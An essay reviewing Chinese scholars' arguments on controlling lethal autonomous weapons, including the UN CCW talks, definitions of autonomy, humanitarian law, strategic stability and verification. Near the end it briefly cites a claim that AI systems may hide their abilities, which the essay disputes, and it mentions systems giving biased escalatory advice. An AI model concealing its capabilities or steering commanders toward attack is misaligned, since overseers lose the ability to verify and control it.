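# Xu Nengwu on military AI and arms control for autonomous weapons

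## Xu Nengwu and the debate on autonomous weapons up to 2019

Xu Nengwu is a professor at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, and works on international security and arms control. Since 2018 Xu has written, mostly with co-authors, on the dangers of military artificial intelligence and on how states might control lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These systems select and attack targets without human intervention and can kill. States have not agreed on a more exact definition, and much of the debate is about whether they can agree on one. Xu publishes as an academic, and Xu's articles are not statements of Chinese government policy, which the government issues through its own diplomats and papers.

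Xu develops the argument over three co-written articles. The first, with Ge Hongchang, appeared in *Contemporary International Relations* in 2018. The second, with Long Kun, appeared in the *Journal of International Security Studies* in 2019 and outlines the debate at the United Nations. In the third, published in 2020 with Long as first author, the two propose a selective ban.

The title of Xu and Ge's 2018 article circulates in two slightly different forms. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019), in their review essay *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war"), cite it as 《致命性自主武器系统及军控思考》 ("Lethal autonomous weapon systems and thoughts on arms control") and put it first in their list of representative research on the subject. Like Xu, both were at NUDT, Zhu as a researcher and Long as a master's student. Liu Yangyue, an associate professor there, published on the same question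 in 2018 and took a gloomier view of it.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Long and Xu take their account of autonomy, and much of their vocabulary for arms control, from Paul Scharre. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the 2012 US policy on autonomy in weapons. Long was one of the three translators of Scharre's book *Army of None*, which appeared in Chinese in 2019.

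Autonomy in Scharre's sense is a machine's ability to carry out some task on its own, and has nothing to do with a soul or free will. It varies along three dimensions, which Zhu and Long explain with household examples.

One dimension is the task. Tasks differ in importance, complexity and risk, and a machine may do one of them alone and leave another to people. A missile that steers itself towards a target a person has chosen is autonomous only in steering.

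Scharre also considers the relation between human and machine, using the "OODA loop" of John Boyd, a US fighter pilot turned theorist, who broke combat down into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes this loop faster and more accurately tends to win. A semi-autonomous weapon performs part of the loop, then waits for a person's authorization, so the human is *in* the loop. A supervised autonomous weapon completes the whole loop unaided while a person watches and can step in, so the human is *on* the loop. With a fully autonomous weapon, the human is *out of* the loop. Long and Xu use the term in the same way, for a weapon that observes, judges, decides and acts without a human taking part or supervising.

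The remaining dimension is the machine's sophistication. An old thermostat is "automatic" because it simply reacts when the temperature crosses a threshold. A programmable digital thermostat is "automated" because it applies fixed rules to several inputs. A driverless car is "autonomous" because the passenger names a destination and the car works out the rest by a process the passenger cannot easily follow. The more complex the system, the harder it is for its user to predict what it will do.

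These dimensions can vary independently, which causes a lot of confusion. A sea mine is about as simple as a thermostat, but once a crew has laid it, no person decides which ship it sinks. Some writers count mines and booby traps as the forerunners of autonomous weapons. A very sophisticated system, by contrast, may do nothing without a human's order.

Writers also disagree about whether any out-of-the-loop weapons exist yet. Scharre puts the Aegis naval air-defence system on the loop and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars, out of it, which would mean fully autonomous weapons are already in service. Yasuyuki Yoshida, a Japanese scholar of international law, took part in the UN talks first as a government delegate and later as an academic. Yoshida (2020), in *自律型致死兵器システムの規制をめぐる最近の動向* ("Recent Trends in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems"), also puts Aegis on the loop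 but treats fully autonomous weapons as not yet existing. A ban would therefore be preventive on Yoshida's account but would apply to existing weapons on Scharre's.

### How the talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty, in force since 1983, that bans or restricts particular conventional weapons through separate protocols. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind. This is a rare case of states outlawing a weapon before it reached the battlefield, partly because they saw little military use for it.

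Campaigners and human rights officials raised the issue of autonomous weapons before the CCW took it up. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which predicted fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental groups began the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The same month, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the matter in a report to the Human Rights Council. States then moved the discussion to the CCW. According to Yoshida, they thought it was a better place because the convention tries to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

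The CCW's member states put LAWS on their agenda in November 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which first met in November 2017. It held two sessions in 2018 and two in 2019.

The GGE works by consensus, so any one delegation can hold up a text. Yoshida was present in August 2019 when the group adopted that year's report. The chair thought the draft was nearly settled and hoped to finish by the evening of 21 August, but delegations argued over single words and adopted the text at 3:08 the next morning, eleven hours after they had begun. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes growing dissatisfaction with the CCW process in later years.

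The group's work in 2019 resulted in eleven guiding principles, the first international guidelines on autonomous weapons, which the CCW's member states endorsed that November. The principles are not a treaty and do not prohibit any weapon. Under them, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to LAWS. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and the interaction between humans and machines must ensure that any use is lawful. States must check whether international law prohibits a new weapon. Developers should consider the risks of hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation, and make risk assessment part of their work. Other principles advise against describing the technology as if it were human and against hampering peaceful uses of AI. Under the last principle, the CCW is an appropriate framework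 for the issue.

### The four disputes and the four forecasts

Xu and Long's 2019 article "Focal points and trends of the arms control debate on lethal autonomous weapon systems under the UN CCW framework" (title translated) sorts the talks into technical, ethical, legal and military questions. It also forecasts four outcomes: a working definition of LAWS, ways of building ethics into weapons, a mechanism for legal review, and a declaration or legal instrument suspending deployment. The forecasts roughly match the questions, and the records of the talks and related writing give a good idea of how likely each outcome was.

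The technical question is what counts as LAWS. By 2019 most parties accepted the core idea of a weapon that picks its own target and attacks it without human judgment in between, but they disagreed over what else the definition should include. The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, and this includes weapons that a human supervises. *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a paper the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave to the CCW, likewise focuses only on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC acknowledged that its definition includes some existing weapons and saw that as an advantage, because it allows real cases to be studied. Britain's definition was much narrower, requiring a system able to choose the best course among many without human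 oversight. China also offered a narrow definition in 2018.

The definition matters because it settles which states would have to give something up. Acheson (2017) reported in *Losing control* that delegates at the GGE's first session also quarrelled over the word "autonomous" itself. Xu and Long's forecast of a *working* definition was sensible because negotiators can use a provisional text without settling every case, but progress towards one has been slow. RSIS (2026), the Singapore school of international studies, found that states were divided in March 2026 on whether the description should mention lethality at all.

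States agreed on little about ethics beyond the idea that ethical perspectives should guide the GGE's work alongside the UN Charter and humanitarian law. Liu argued in *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance* that the main motive for the campaign for control outside the group was moral, above all the objection to machines that kill on their own. The ICRC told the GGE in a paper in April 2018 that humans must keep control over weapon systems and the use of force. *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), in Arms Control Today, reprinted the paper's summary.

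Zhu and Long, following Scharre, distinguish between people who judge autonomous weapons by results and people who judge them by rules, and the two approaches lead to different conclusions. For those who judge by results, the question is whether the weapons would kill more people or fewer. They might kill more, because soldiers sometimes let an enemy go out of pity, which a machine would never do, and because taking people out of the decision to kill also removes the guilt that restrains them. They might also kill fewer. Machines do not rape, torture or take revenge, they may aim better, and engineers could in theory fit them with an "ethical governor", a component that blocks unlawful acts.

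The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a rule-based argument that a killing decided by an algorithm violates human dignity, whatever the death toll, because no person has deliberated over it. Scharre answers that no law or tradition has ever given enemies a right to a dignified death, and that machine guns and bombs do not provide one. This reply seems right about dignity but is weaker against the point about deliberation, since a person does decide to drop a bomb.

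Xu and Long's forecast that states would look for ways to build ethics into weapons concerns only the argument from results. A good enough ethical governor might satisfy someone who judges weapons by their casualties, but it could not satisfy Asaro, because the better it works, the less reason there is to keep a human in the decision.

The legal question had the widest agreement. Almost every state in the informal meetings said that humanitarian law applies to LAWS, and many said that reviews of new weapons are important for compliance. The trouble is in applying the rules. Zhu and Long go through three of them:

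- *Distinction* requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones. Image recognition helps with clearly marked equipment, but police, insurgents and civilians mix on real battlefields, and trained soldiers get this wrong too.
- *Proportionality* forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain. This is easy in the deep sea or in space, where there are no civilians. In a city it takes moral reasoning that the AI of 2019 did not have.
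- The ban on *unnecessary suffering* hardly touches LAWS, because it concerns how a weapon injures, and autonomy concerns how a weapon decides.

Another rule protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, and an enemy could trick a machine by faking either. Autonomous weapons also raise the problem of an "accountability gap", because if one kills civilians by mistake, perhaps nobody would be guilty. The GGE replied in 2019 that the law binds states and individuals, never machines. This principle establishes where responsibility ought to lie, but not which commander or programmer a court should convict.

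Some states held that existing law is enough if everyone applies it, while others held that human control over such weapons needs new rules. States also used different terms for the human role. Yoshida lists the need for "meaningful human control" among the points settled in 2016, but the United States kept referring to "appropriate" human judgment. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains that the United States used this word in its April 2018 paper to mean that no single standard fits every case.

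The forecast of a legal review mechanism was probably the safest of the four. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the guiding principles repeat the duty. But each state reviews its own weapons. The GGE's 2019 report only encouraged states to build up good practice in these national reviews, and an international body with the power to review a state's weapons would be a far bigger step.

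The military advantages of autonomous weapons raise the question of whether states that want them would ever hold back. Zhu and Long list three advantages. Autonomy saves labour, since a remotely piloted Predator drone needs dozens of people to fly it and analyse its data. It is also fast, which matters most when many missiles arrive at once, and it keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link. According to Acheson, speakers on military effects at the GGE's first session were generally more favourable to LAWS than those on law and ethics. States agreed on a list of dangers, including unintended attacks, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists, but drew opposite conclusions from it. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) called for a pre-emptive ban, and some developing countries also wanted prohibition. The United States replied that autonomy already strengthens defence, for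 example by helping the crews of the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system aim at incoming fire.

Xu and Long's forecast of a declaration or legal instrument suspending deployment looks bold against this background. Writing a year earlier in the same journal, Liu thought a concrete control regime unlikely because the strategic incentives to develop and use the weapons were too strong and the major powers had little wish for a substantial agreement. Liu expected "soft law", meaning non-binding norms, and wanted China to take a more positive part in making them while protecting its strategic interests. The two positions overlap, since a political declaration is itself soft law, but they differ on a binding suspension. Liu has been right on that point so far. No treaty specific to these weapons existed in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*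 (2026).

A suspension of deployment is also only one possible design. Scharre had offered four: a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a code of conduct, and a general principle about the role of human judgment in war. Zhu and Long complained that Scharre listed these without working any of them out. Long and Xu tried to improve on his list in 2020.

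## Security risks and obstacles to control

In a 2020 article in *Global Review* (*Guoji Zhanwang*), a Shanghai journal of international affairs, Long and Xu begin by explaining why states should control LAWS and why they had failed to do so. They warn that LAWS could lower the threshold for war, start an arms race, fall into the hands of terrorists, harm civilians, and damage strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms.

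These five worries were standard among Chinese writers. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, quote another author who lists four of them in one sentence. Long and Xu also treat them briefly, and some are much better supported than others. The claims about an arms race and terrorists rest on a proper argument, which Long and Xu cite from Altmann and Sauer (2017), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. The claims about the threshold for war and about civilians are plausible, but there are also effects in the opposite direction. The claim about strategic stability is mostly assertion, since Long and Xu concede that these weapons' effect on it is still unclear.

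### War, arms races and terrorists

The usual argument that autonomous weapons make it easier to start a war is that a government sending machines instead of soldiers expects fewer deaths on its own side, so it risks less political damage by starting one. This seems right, but it also applies to remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles. Autonomy mainly adds scale, since a state no longer needs a crew for every aircraft. A government can also accept the loss of a machine more easily than the death of a pilot, which might keep some incidents from growing into wars. It is unclear which effect is larger.

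Zhu Qichao, Chen Xi and Long Kun (2020) studied a real case in *无人机作战与纳卡冲突* ("Drone warfare and the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict", title translated). Drones were crucial to Azerbaijan's success against Armenia in autumn 2020, partly because Armenia was weak at both using and stopping them. They expect such gains to shrink as other states improve their defences. If they are right, the temptation to start a war is greatest while one side has a clear lead, which may not last. However, the case concerns drones in general, not fully autonomous weapons.

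The arms race argument is stronger. Altmann and Sauer argue that because remote control links cause a delay, a drone that has to wait for its operator will tend to lose to one that doesn't. Each side therefore has a reason to take the human out, and a stronger one if it suspects its rival is about to. Neither knows exactly how far the other has got, so both speed up to be safe. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only in things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare, but conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to think again.

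Zhu, Chen and Long thought that the military advantages of drones were already speeding up an arms race among the major powers. Such a race makes control harder, because weapons development can move faster than talks on a preventive ban.

Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons are easier to build than nuclear ones, because they need software and parts that civilian industry already makes rather than ores, centrifuges and a huge state programme. The laser sensors that driverless cars use to detect their surroundings, for example, had recently fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Altmann and Sauer think that second- or third-tier states, and perhaps non-state groups such as terrorists, could already build crude autonomous weapons that a professional army would reject as unreliable.

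The possibility that armed groups could build autonomous weapons from parts bought in a shop is a good reason to worry, but it complicates the case for a treaty. A treaty binds states, and these groups would not need a state to supply them. Arms control could still keep more sophisticated military systems from reaching them.

The danger to civilians, already in dispute at the UN, depends on how well autonomous weapons tell civilians from fighters and on what soldiers would have done in their place. An AI system may also mistake its own malfunction for a threat, a risk that gets less attention. A Chinese author whom Su and Yuan quote lists it alongside the failure to tell civilians from fighters.

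### Strategic stability

In a June 2020 article with Wen Lihao, which Su and Yuan cite, Long listed possible uses of AI in nuclear forces: improving command and communications, improving tracking in missile defence, and helping delivery systems steer more accurately and resist jamming. Neither this list nor Long and Xu's article explains the steps by which a crisis would turn into a war.

Another Chinese author, Huang Zhong (2020), argues in *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons", title translated) that a state with a lead in AI will be more willing to use or threaten to use strategic nuclear weapons to gain an overall advantage. Huang also argues that a state that expects to lose an AI-driven conventional war may resort to tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally, even if no machine malfunctions.

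The fullest account is *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US military AI on China–US strategic stability", title translated), which Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao published in *Global Review* in 2025, five years after Long and Xu. Like Cold War theorists, they divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms race stability. Crisis stability is high when neither side would gain much by launching a nuclear strike first. Arms race stability is high when one side's build-up does not provoke the other to build up too. Long and Xu's fear of an arms race concerns arms race stability, so their fifth danger must mainly add a concern about crises.

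Ding and Jiang see two ways in which US military AI could weaken crisis stability. The first concerns the incentive to strike:

1. AI helps US surveillance to find China's missile bases and missile submarines.
2. Fewer Chinese weapons would then survive an American first strike. This matters a great deal to China, which has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and so relies on being able to retaliate.
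3. AI also improves US missile defence, which could stop more of the weapons that survived.
4. The United States would therefore have more to gain from striking first, and nuclear war would become more likely.

Bad advice from AI could also lead to escalation. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but Ding and Jiang doubt that the human will really decide. Commanders have very little time. They report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University used AI and other tools to cut a decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. People also trust machines too readily. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed targets in Gaza, said they did little more than approve its choices.

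An AI system's advice may be wrong for several reasons. Developers have little data on nuclear crises to train it on. The same base or missile may serve nuclear and conventional forces, so a system could misread a limited attack as an attempt to destroy a nuclear arsenal. An enemy can feed the system false radar signals. A system whose developers assume a hostile China may learn to recommend attack.

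The argument about bad advice seems the more convincing of the two, because it requires only a hurried person and a faulty system. It also doesn't depend on autonomous weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation's *How is AI integrated in military decision-making?* (2025) similarly warns that systems that only advise commanders may fail, meet circumstances they cannot handle, or be hacked. A ban on LAWS would leave these risks in place, so the argument supports Long and Xu's case less than it might seem to.

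The argument about first strikes is more doubtful. Some of Ding and Jiang's examples, such as a drone tanker that refuelled a carrier fighter, have little to do with destroying a nuclear arsenal. Several Chinese experts in Su and Yuan's survey also reject the conclusion. They accept that AI could in theory improve the search for nuclear weapons, but think that data is limited and that enough weapons would still survive and get through missile defences. If so, no major power would have a reason to strike first.

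Another Chinese author answers that it is enough for AI to make the threat of retaliation less credible, without destroying the ability to retaliate. This depends on whether governments in a crisis act on how many of their weapons would really survive or on how many they fear losing. If they act on their fears, rumours about AI surveillance could do harm even if the surveillance works badly. The sceptics' point about the physical balance is reasonable, but it does not settle what a frightened government would do.

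On arms race stability, Ding and Jiang argue that China feels compelled to respond to American advances, and that the number of companies involved makes the technology harder to contain. They add that secrecy makes both problems worse. States arm against the threat they perceive, so they need ways to show that their intentions are defensive and to let others check their capabilities. Ding and Jiang argue that AI makes this difficult because nobody can easily read the reasoning of a modern AI model. This confuses the model's reasoning with the government's plans, which are what a rival mostly wants to know. Their better point is that a drone can watch a border or bomb a base, so owning one reveals little about its owner's intentions.

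Their advice fits badly with their theory. They define an unstable arms race as one in which a build-up provokes a response, and they describe China's new missiles and drones as such a response. Yet they recommend that China build up its capacity for intelligentized warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI pervades weapons and command. They also propose talks and limits on AI in nuclear systems, but they blame the race almost entirely on the United States.

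Comparisons with the Cold War can also mislead. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) warn in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy", title translated) that comparisons with nuclear weapons hide differences in how the technologies work, and that a US–Soviet frame leaves out everyone except the two great powers. This is a fair criticism of a theory built around two governments, given the role Altmann and Sauer expect smaller states and private firms to play. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) partly avoids the problem by treating proliferation as a separate risk from miscalculation and escalation.

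### Why states have not agreed

Long and Xu begin their account of the obstacles with definitions of autonomous weapons. They place the British Defence Ministry's definition at the strict end and those of Asaro and the physicist Mark Gubrud, which include much less capable weapons, at the loose end. A ban that used the British definition might cover no weapon that any state was about to build.

States can exploit a narrow definition of autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer point out that the British ministry described its experimental combat drone Taranis as "fully autonomous", with almost no need for operator input, but also insisted that weapons would always be under human control. A narrow definition makes it easier to hold both positions. There are also honest reasons for defining the term narrowly. The ICRC, which prefers a broad definition, noted in 2016 that supporters of narrow ones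 mainly wanted to single out the weapons of greatest concern.

The next obstacle is a lack of political will. Long and Xu give the number of states that supported a ban in 2019 as 29 in their text but 28 in a footnote. More importantly, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' list includes China, which supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. The total therefore includes at least one state that wished to keep working on the weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and Israel opposed a ban, and an agreement without them would leave out much of the most advanced work.

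Campaigners and governments also approached a ban differently. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) calls a ban the duty of every country, while governments asked what they would lose by it and suspected their rivals of asking the same. One Chinese author in Su and Yuan's survey thinks the United States joined the talks partly to gain time to build a decisive lead. Su and Yuan find that many in China still see arms control as a possible limit on China's power. Even people who favour control disagree about what form it should take. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that some drew on the lessons of earlier arms control, others wanted a complete ban on LAWS, and others wanted to regulate how the technology develops. They expected none of these approaches to prevail soon.

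States lack the will to control LAWS because the weapons are militarily tempting. Su and Yuan quote another Chinese author who argues that arms control tends to succeed when a weapon has limited military value and terrible effects, and tends to fail when the weapon could decide a war, however terrible it is. By this rule, blinding lasers were a good candidate for control, but LAWS are a poor one. Liu, the NUDT scholar who doubted that states would agree on a concrete regime, thought AI mattered in international politics mainly because it might change how strategic capabilities are distributed among states, and a government that believes this will be slow to give up the weapons.

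### Three technical problems

Long and Xu name three technical problems that would remain even if governments wanted an agreement: distinguishing degrees of autonomy, assigning blame, and verifying what software does.

Autonomy increases gradually, so any line between permitted and banned weapons will have hard cases close to it. Altmann and Sauer give the example of a defensive system that automatically fires back at the source of an attack. Its makers can call it automatic because it follows set rules, but it picks a target that no person has chosen. It is hard even to say whether the system is defensive. Negotiators can draw a line and accept some odd results, as they do in other treaties, but a software update could later move a weapon across that line.

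Assigning blame for an autonomous attack is difficult because many people contribute to it. A programmer writes the code, a company trains the system, an officer approves it, and a commander deploys it, perhaps without any of them expecting what it does. A Chinese writer cited in Su and Yuan's survey describes such a weapon as a fusion of weapon and combatant. It makes judgments as a soldier does, but no court can punish it because it has no legal personality.

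Keeping a human in the loop is a limited safeguard. If an operator approves nearly everything a system suggests, as Lavender's operators reportedly did, the person held legally responsible may have had little real influence over the outcome. Opaque systems also make a treaty harder to enforce. A state whose weapon attacked without human approval could blame a malfunction or a hack, and other states might be unable to disprove the claim.

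Verification, the means of checking that parties comply, is the hardest of the three. Long and Xu give the example of face recognition, which can find missing children or pick out people to kill. The software turns each face a camera captures into a set of numbers and compares these with a stored list. The system is harmless if the list holds photographs of missing children and a police officer receives the alerts, but it is part of an autonomous weapon if the list holds photographs of enemy commanders and an armed drone receives the alerts. The recognition software can be identical in both cases, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from studying it.

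The inspector would have to see the list, the connection to the weapon, and the rule on whether a person must confirm each attack. Armies have good reasons to keep all three secret, and an engineer could change any of them after the inspection.

Military AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, for which inspectors can look for nuclear material, facilities, test sites and launchers. Ding and Jiang point out that military AI can go unnoticed in ordinary computing centres, that commercial competition changes it quickly, and that even inspectors with full access might not understand its training data and parameters. They also claim that AI systems may hide their abilities because engineers make them "robust". This last reason is weak, because Ding and Jiang define robustness as the ability to keep working under varied or hostile conditions, which does not imply deception.

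Limited verification may be possible because software cannot kill anyone without a weapon. Inspectors could in principle count a state's armed drones and missiles to set an upper limit on how many autonomous ones it might have. But a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, so the count would not show how many still waited for a person's order before firing.

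## The 2020 proposal for a selective ban

Despite these obstacles, Long and Xu think states can control LAWS if they ban only weapons that are free of all human control. China's Office for International Military Cooperation, which handles the armed forces' foreign relations, commissioned the project behind the article. This helps explain why the article includes advice to China, but it does not make that advice official policy. Long and Xu went further than China's diplomats had on one important point, by proposing to ban the development of these weapons as well as their use.

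### The legal case

Long and Xu begin by doubting that a fully autonomous weapon could comply with humanitarian law. Distinction requires more than recognizing uniforms. Civilians who join the fighting lose legal protection only while they take part, so a machine would have to determine what a person is doing and why. *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law*, an ICRC blog post that presents a Chinese view and not the ICRC's own, argues that AI weapons can hardly tell whether someone is willing to fight. Proportionality depends on the commander's plans. A bridge is a far more valuable target on the morning the enemy means to cross it than a week later, and a machine without that information cannot weigh the value of attacking it against the harm to people living nearby.

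The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to check that a target is military and to choose the means likely to do civilians the least harm. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. People can do most of this before they launch an ordinary missile. But if a weapon searches an area for hours, a bus may enter that area long after the launch. If nobody can stop the weapon, it would have to detect the bus and call off the attack itself.

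To spare people who are out of the fight, a machine would have to interpret raised hands, a body that has stopped moving or a pilot parachuting from a disabled plane, perhaps at night through an infrared camera. Soldiers also misread these signs, but one who is unsure can hold fire and shout.

The Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. Lawyers disagree over whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides how they read other rules. In a 2016 paper, the ICRC asked whether humanity and public conscience allow a machine to decide who lives and dies with no person involved, even if the machine could obey every other rule.

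The first four doubts are about what machines can do, and AI has improved enormously since 2020, so some of them may already be weaker. A permanent ban would then have to rest mainly on the Martens Clause, the vaguest of the five. The ICRC blog post has the same difficulty. It calls for a total ban on highly lethal AI weapons because a machine cannot understand the right to life, but concedes that this argument is ethical, not legal.

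Long and Xu also suggest banning systems aimed at people and being more lenient towards systems aimed at objects. This makes sense given the legal problems, since an incoming rocket cannot surrender or be a civilian. The argument is weaker for tanks and warships, which have crews. The idea has some support at the UN, where the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) recommends restricting the use of LAWS to military objects, though states have reached only provisional consensus on this draft.

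However, a test based on the target can conflict with a test based on human control. Suppose a border gun picks out intruders while a guard watches and can switch it off. The gun targets people, but it is under some human control. A torpedo that waits on the seabed for a passing warship targets an object, but the crew that launched it may be unable to recall it. The first test would ban the gun and treat the torpedo more leniently, and the second would do the opposite.

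### The mechanisms

Long and Xu want better legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36, an additional CCW protocol, the selective ban, and verification. They also want responsibility to follow the chain of command.

A legal review, as the ICRC blog post describes it, covers four questions about a weapon: whether a treaty already bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering or severe and lasting environmental damage, whether it is likely to strike indiscriminately, and whether it conflicts with the Martens Clause. A reviewer can answer most of these questions for an artillery shell by studying the shell. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the reviewer also has to predict how well it will comply with the rules of targeting in places where nobody has tested it. The ICRC pointed out in 2016 that there were no standard methods for testing this and no agreed level of reliability, and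 that few states were carrying out the reviews properly.

Long and Xu are right to want better reviews, but a review reassures other states only if they can see some of it. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, complains that China is legally required to carry out these reviews but reveals very little about them, and that other major powers are no more open. The GGE's draft encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also recommends a new review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets, which is important for weapons whose software changes often.

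The additional protocol would put the ban into the CCW, to which the major military powers already belong. China had proposed something similar. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes a Chinese position paper from December 2016 that supported a binding protocol modelled on the one against blinding lasers. The difficulty is that the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the GGE's April 2018 session, lists France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States as explicitly rejecting talks on new law. Even in November 2026, states left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

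Long and Xu's ban would cover development as well as use, which makes it stricter than the one China's delegation supported, but it would apply to few weapons. States could keep any system that a person operates or supervises. Governments would mostly be giving up weapons they don't want anyway, so the ban would be easier to accept but would also change less.

### The advice to China

Long and Xu advise China to pursue control through the UN and to start with autonomous nuclear weapons. This is a sensible place to begin, because a mistake would be catastrophic and it is hard to see what a government would gain by letting a machine decide on a nuclear strike. But the CCW deals with conventional weapons, so states would probably have to negotiate limits on them in another forum. Even under a rule that a human must approve every launch, a hurried commander could trust the machine's advice too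 much.

They also want China to define LAWS narrowly and to protect civilian AI. Official policy was similar on civilian AI. China's 2018 position paper, as Kania quotes it, opposed any "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI. A narrow definition would make a treaty less likely to cover ordinary image recognition or driverless cars. But a treaty could also exempt civilian uses directly, so the need to protect civilian AI is not by itself a reason to exempt weapons.

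Finally, Long and Xu advise China to keep developing military AI in case the talks fail. They cite the US withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left in August 2019, accusing Russia of violating the treaty. Long and Xu reason that China would be unwise to rely on an agreement about autonomous weapons when a great power has left a treaty that had lasted three decades.

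This is a fair reason for caution, but the INF Treaty offers other lessons too. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it and inspected each other's sites, so it achieved a great deal before it collapsed. American officials complained that China, which had never joined, remained free to build the same kinds of missile. That suggests a treaty on LAWS should include every major military power from the start. If each government keeps building in case the others defect, the result may look much like the arms race that Long and Xu want to prevent.

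### Three weapons and two definitions

Long and Xu praise the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. In its 2016 paper, the ICRC specifies that selecting includes searching for, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes damaging or destroying it. But Long and Xu characterize LAWS by three features: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes, and nobody can stop it once it has started. The two approaches give very different results when applied to real types of weapon.

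| Weapon | ICRC definition | Lethal? | No human intervention? | Impossible to stop? | Has all three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose remote pilot chooses each target and fires | Not autonomous | Yes | No | No | No |
| Air defence gun that fires by itself while an operator watches | Autonomous | Yes, if it can hit crewed aircraft | No, because the operator can step in | No | No |
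| Loitering munition that picks its own target but has an abort function | Autonomous | Yes | Yes, if nobody uses the abort function | No | No |

Neither approach counts a remotely piloted drone as autonomous, because a person performs both critical functions, even though the drone may fly itself for hours.

The disagreement over the air defence gun is about supervision. The gun detects, selects and fires at incoming rockets, and the operator's role is to interrupt if something goes wrong. The ICRC counts such guns as autonomous but considers them controlled by several things, including the ability to switch them off, their single task, their limited range of targets and their fixed surroundings. For Long and Xu, a human remains on the loop, so the gun falls outside the ban. This seems reasonable, because few people want to outlaw a gun that protects a ship from missiles, and the ICRC's definition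 identifies weapons for study without calling for a ban on all of them.

The loitering munition is a more serious problem for Long and Xu. It circles over an area, finds something that matches its target profile, such as a tank, and dives into it, possibly without anyone having seen the tank first. The ICRC's definition covers the munition, but under Long and Xu's approach an abort function is enough to exempt it, even if the operator has two seconds to use it or is watching fifty munitions at once. The munition's status may also depend on its radio link, because the abort function is useless if the enemy jams the signal. Yet one of the main reasons to make a weapon autonomous is to let it work without a link.

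A few existing weapons might have all three features. The ICRC mentions torpedoes that lie still under water for long periods and then attack by themselves, and notes that underwater systems are especially hard to stay in contact with. If the crew cannot recall such a torpedo, Long and Xu's approach would seem to cover it, although the torpedo is probably much less worrying than a swarm of loitering munitions aimed at soldiers.

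Long and Xu's praise for the ICRC's definition is hard to reconcile with their advice that China should define LAWS narrowly. They could coherently use the ICRC's definition to decide which weapons to discuss and their own features to decide which to ban. But they would then need some rules for the many weapons that would be discussed but not banned, and better national reviews are a weak substitute for such rules.

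### Is the Chinese definition too narrow?

Long and Xu's three features correspond to the first three of five that China proposed in its position paper of April 2018. Kania quotes all of them:

1. *Lethality.*
2. *Autonomy*, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task.
3. *Impossibility of termination*, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started.
4. *Indiscriminate effect*, meaning that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
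5. *Evolution*, meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

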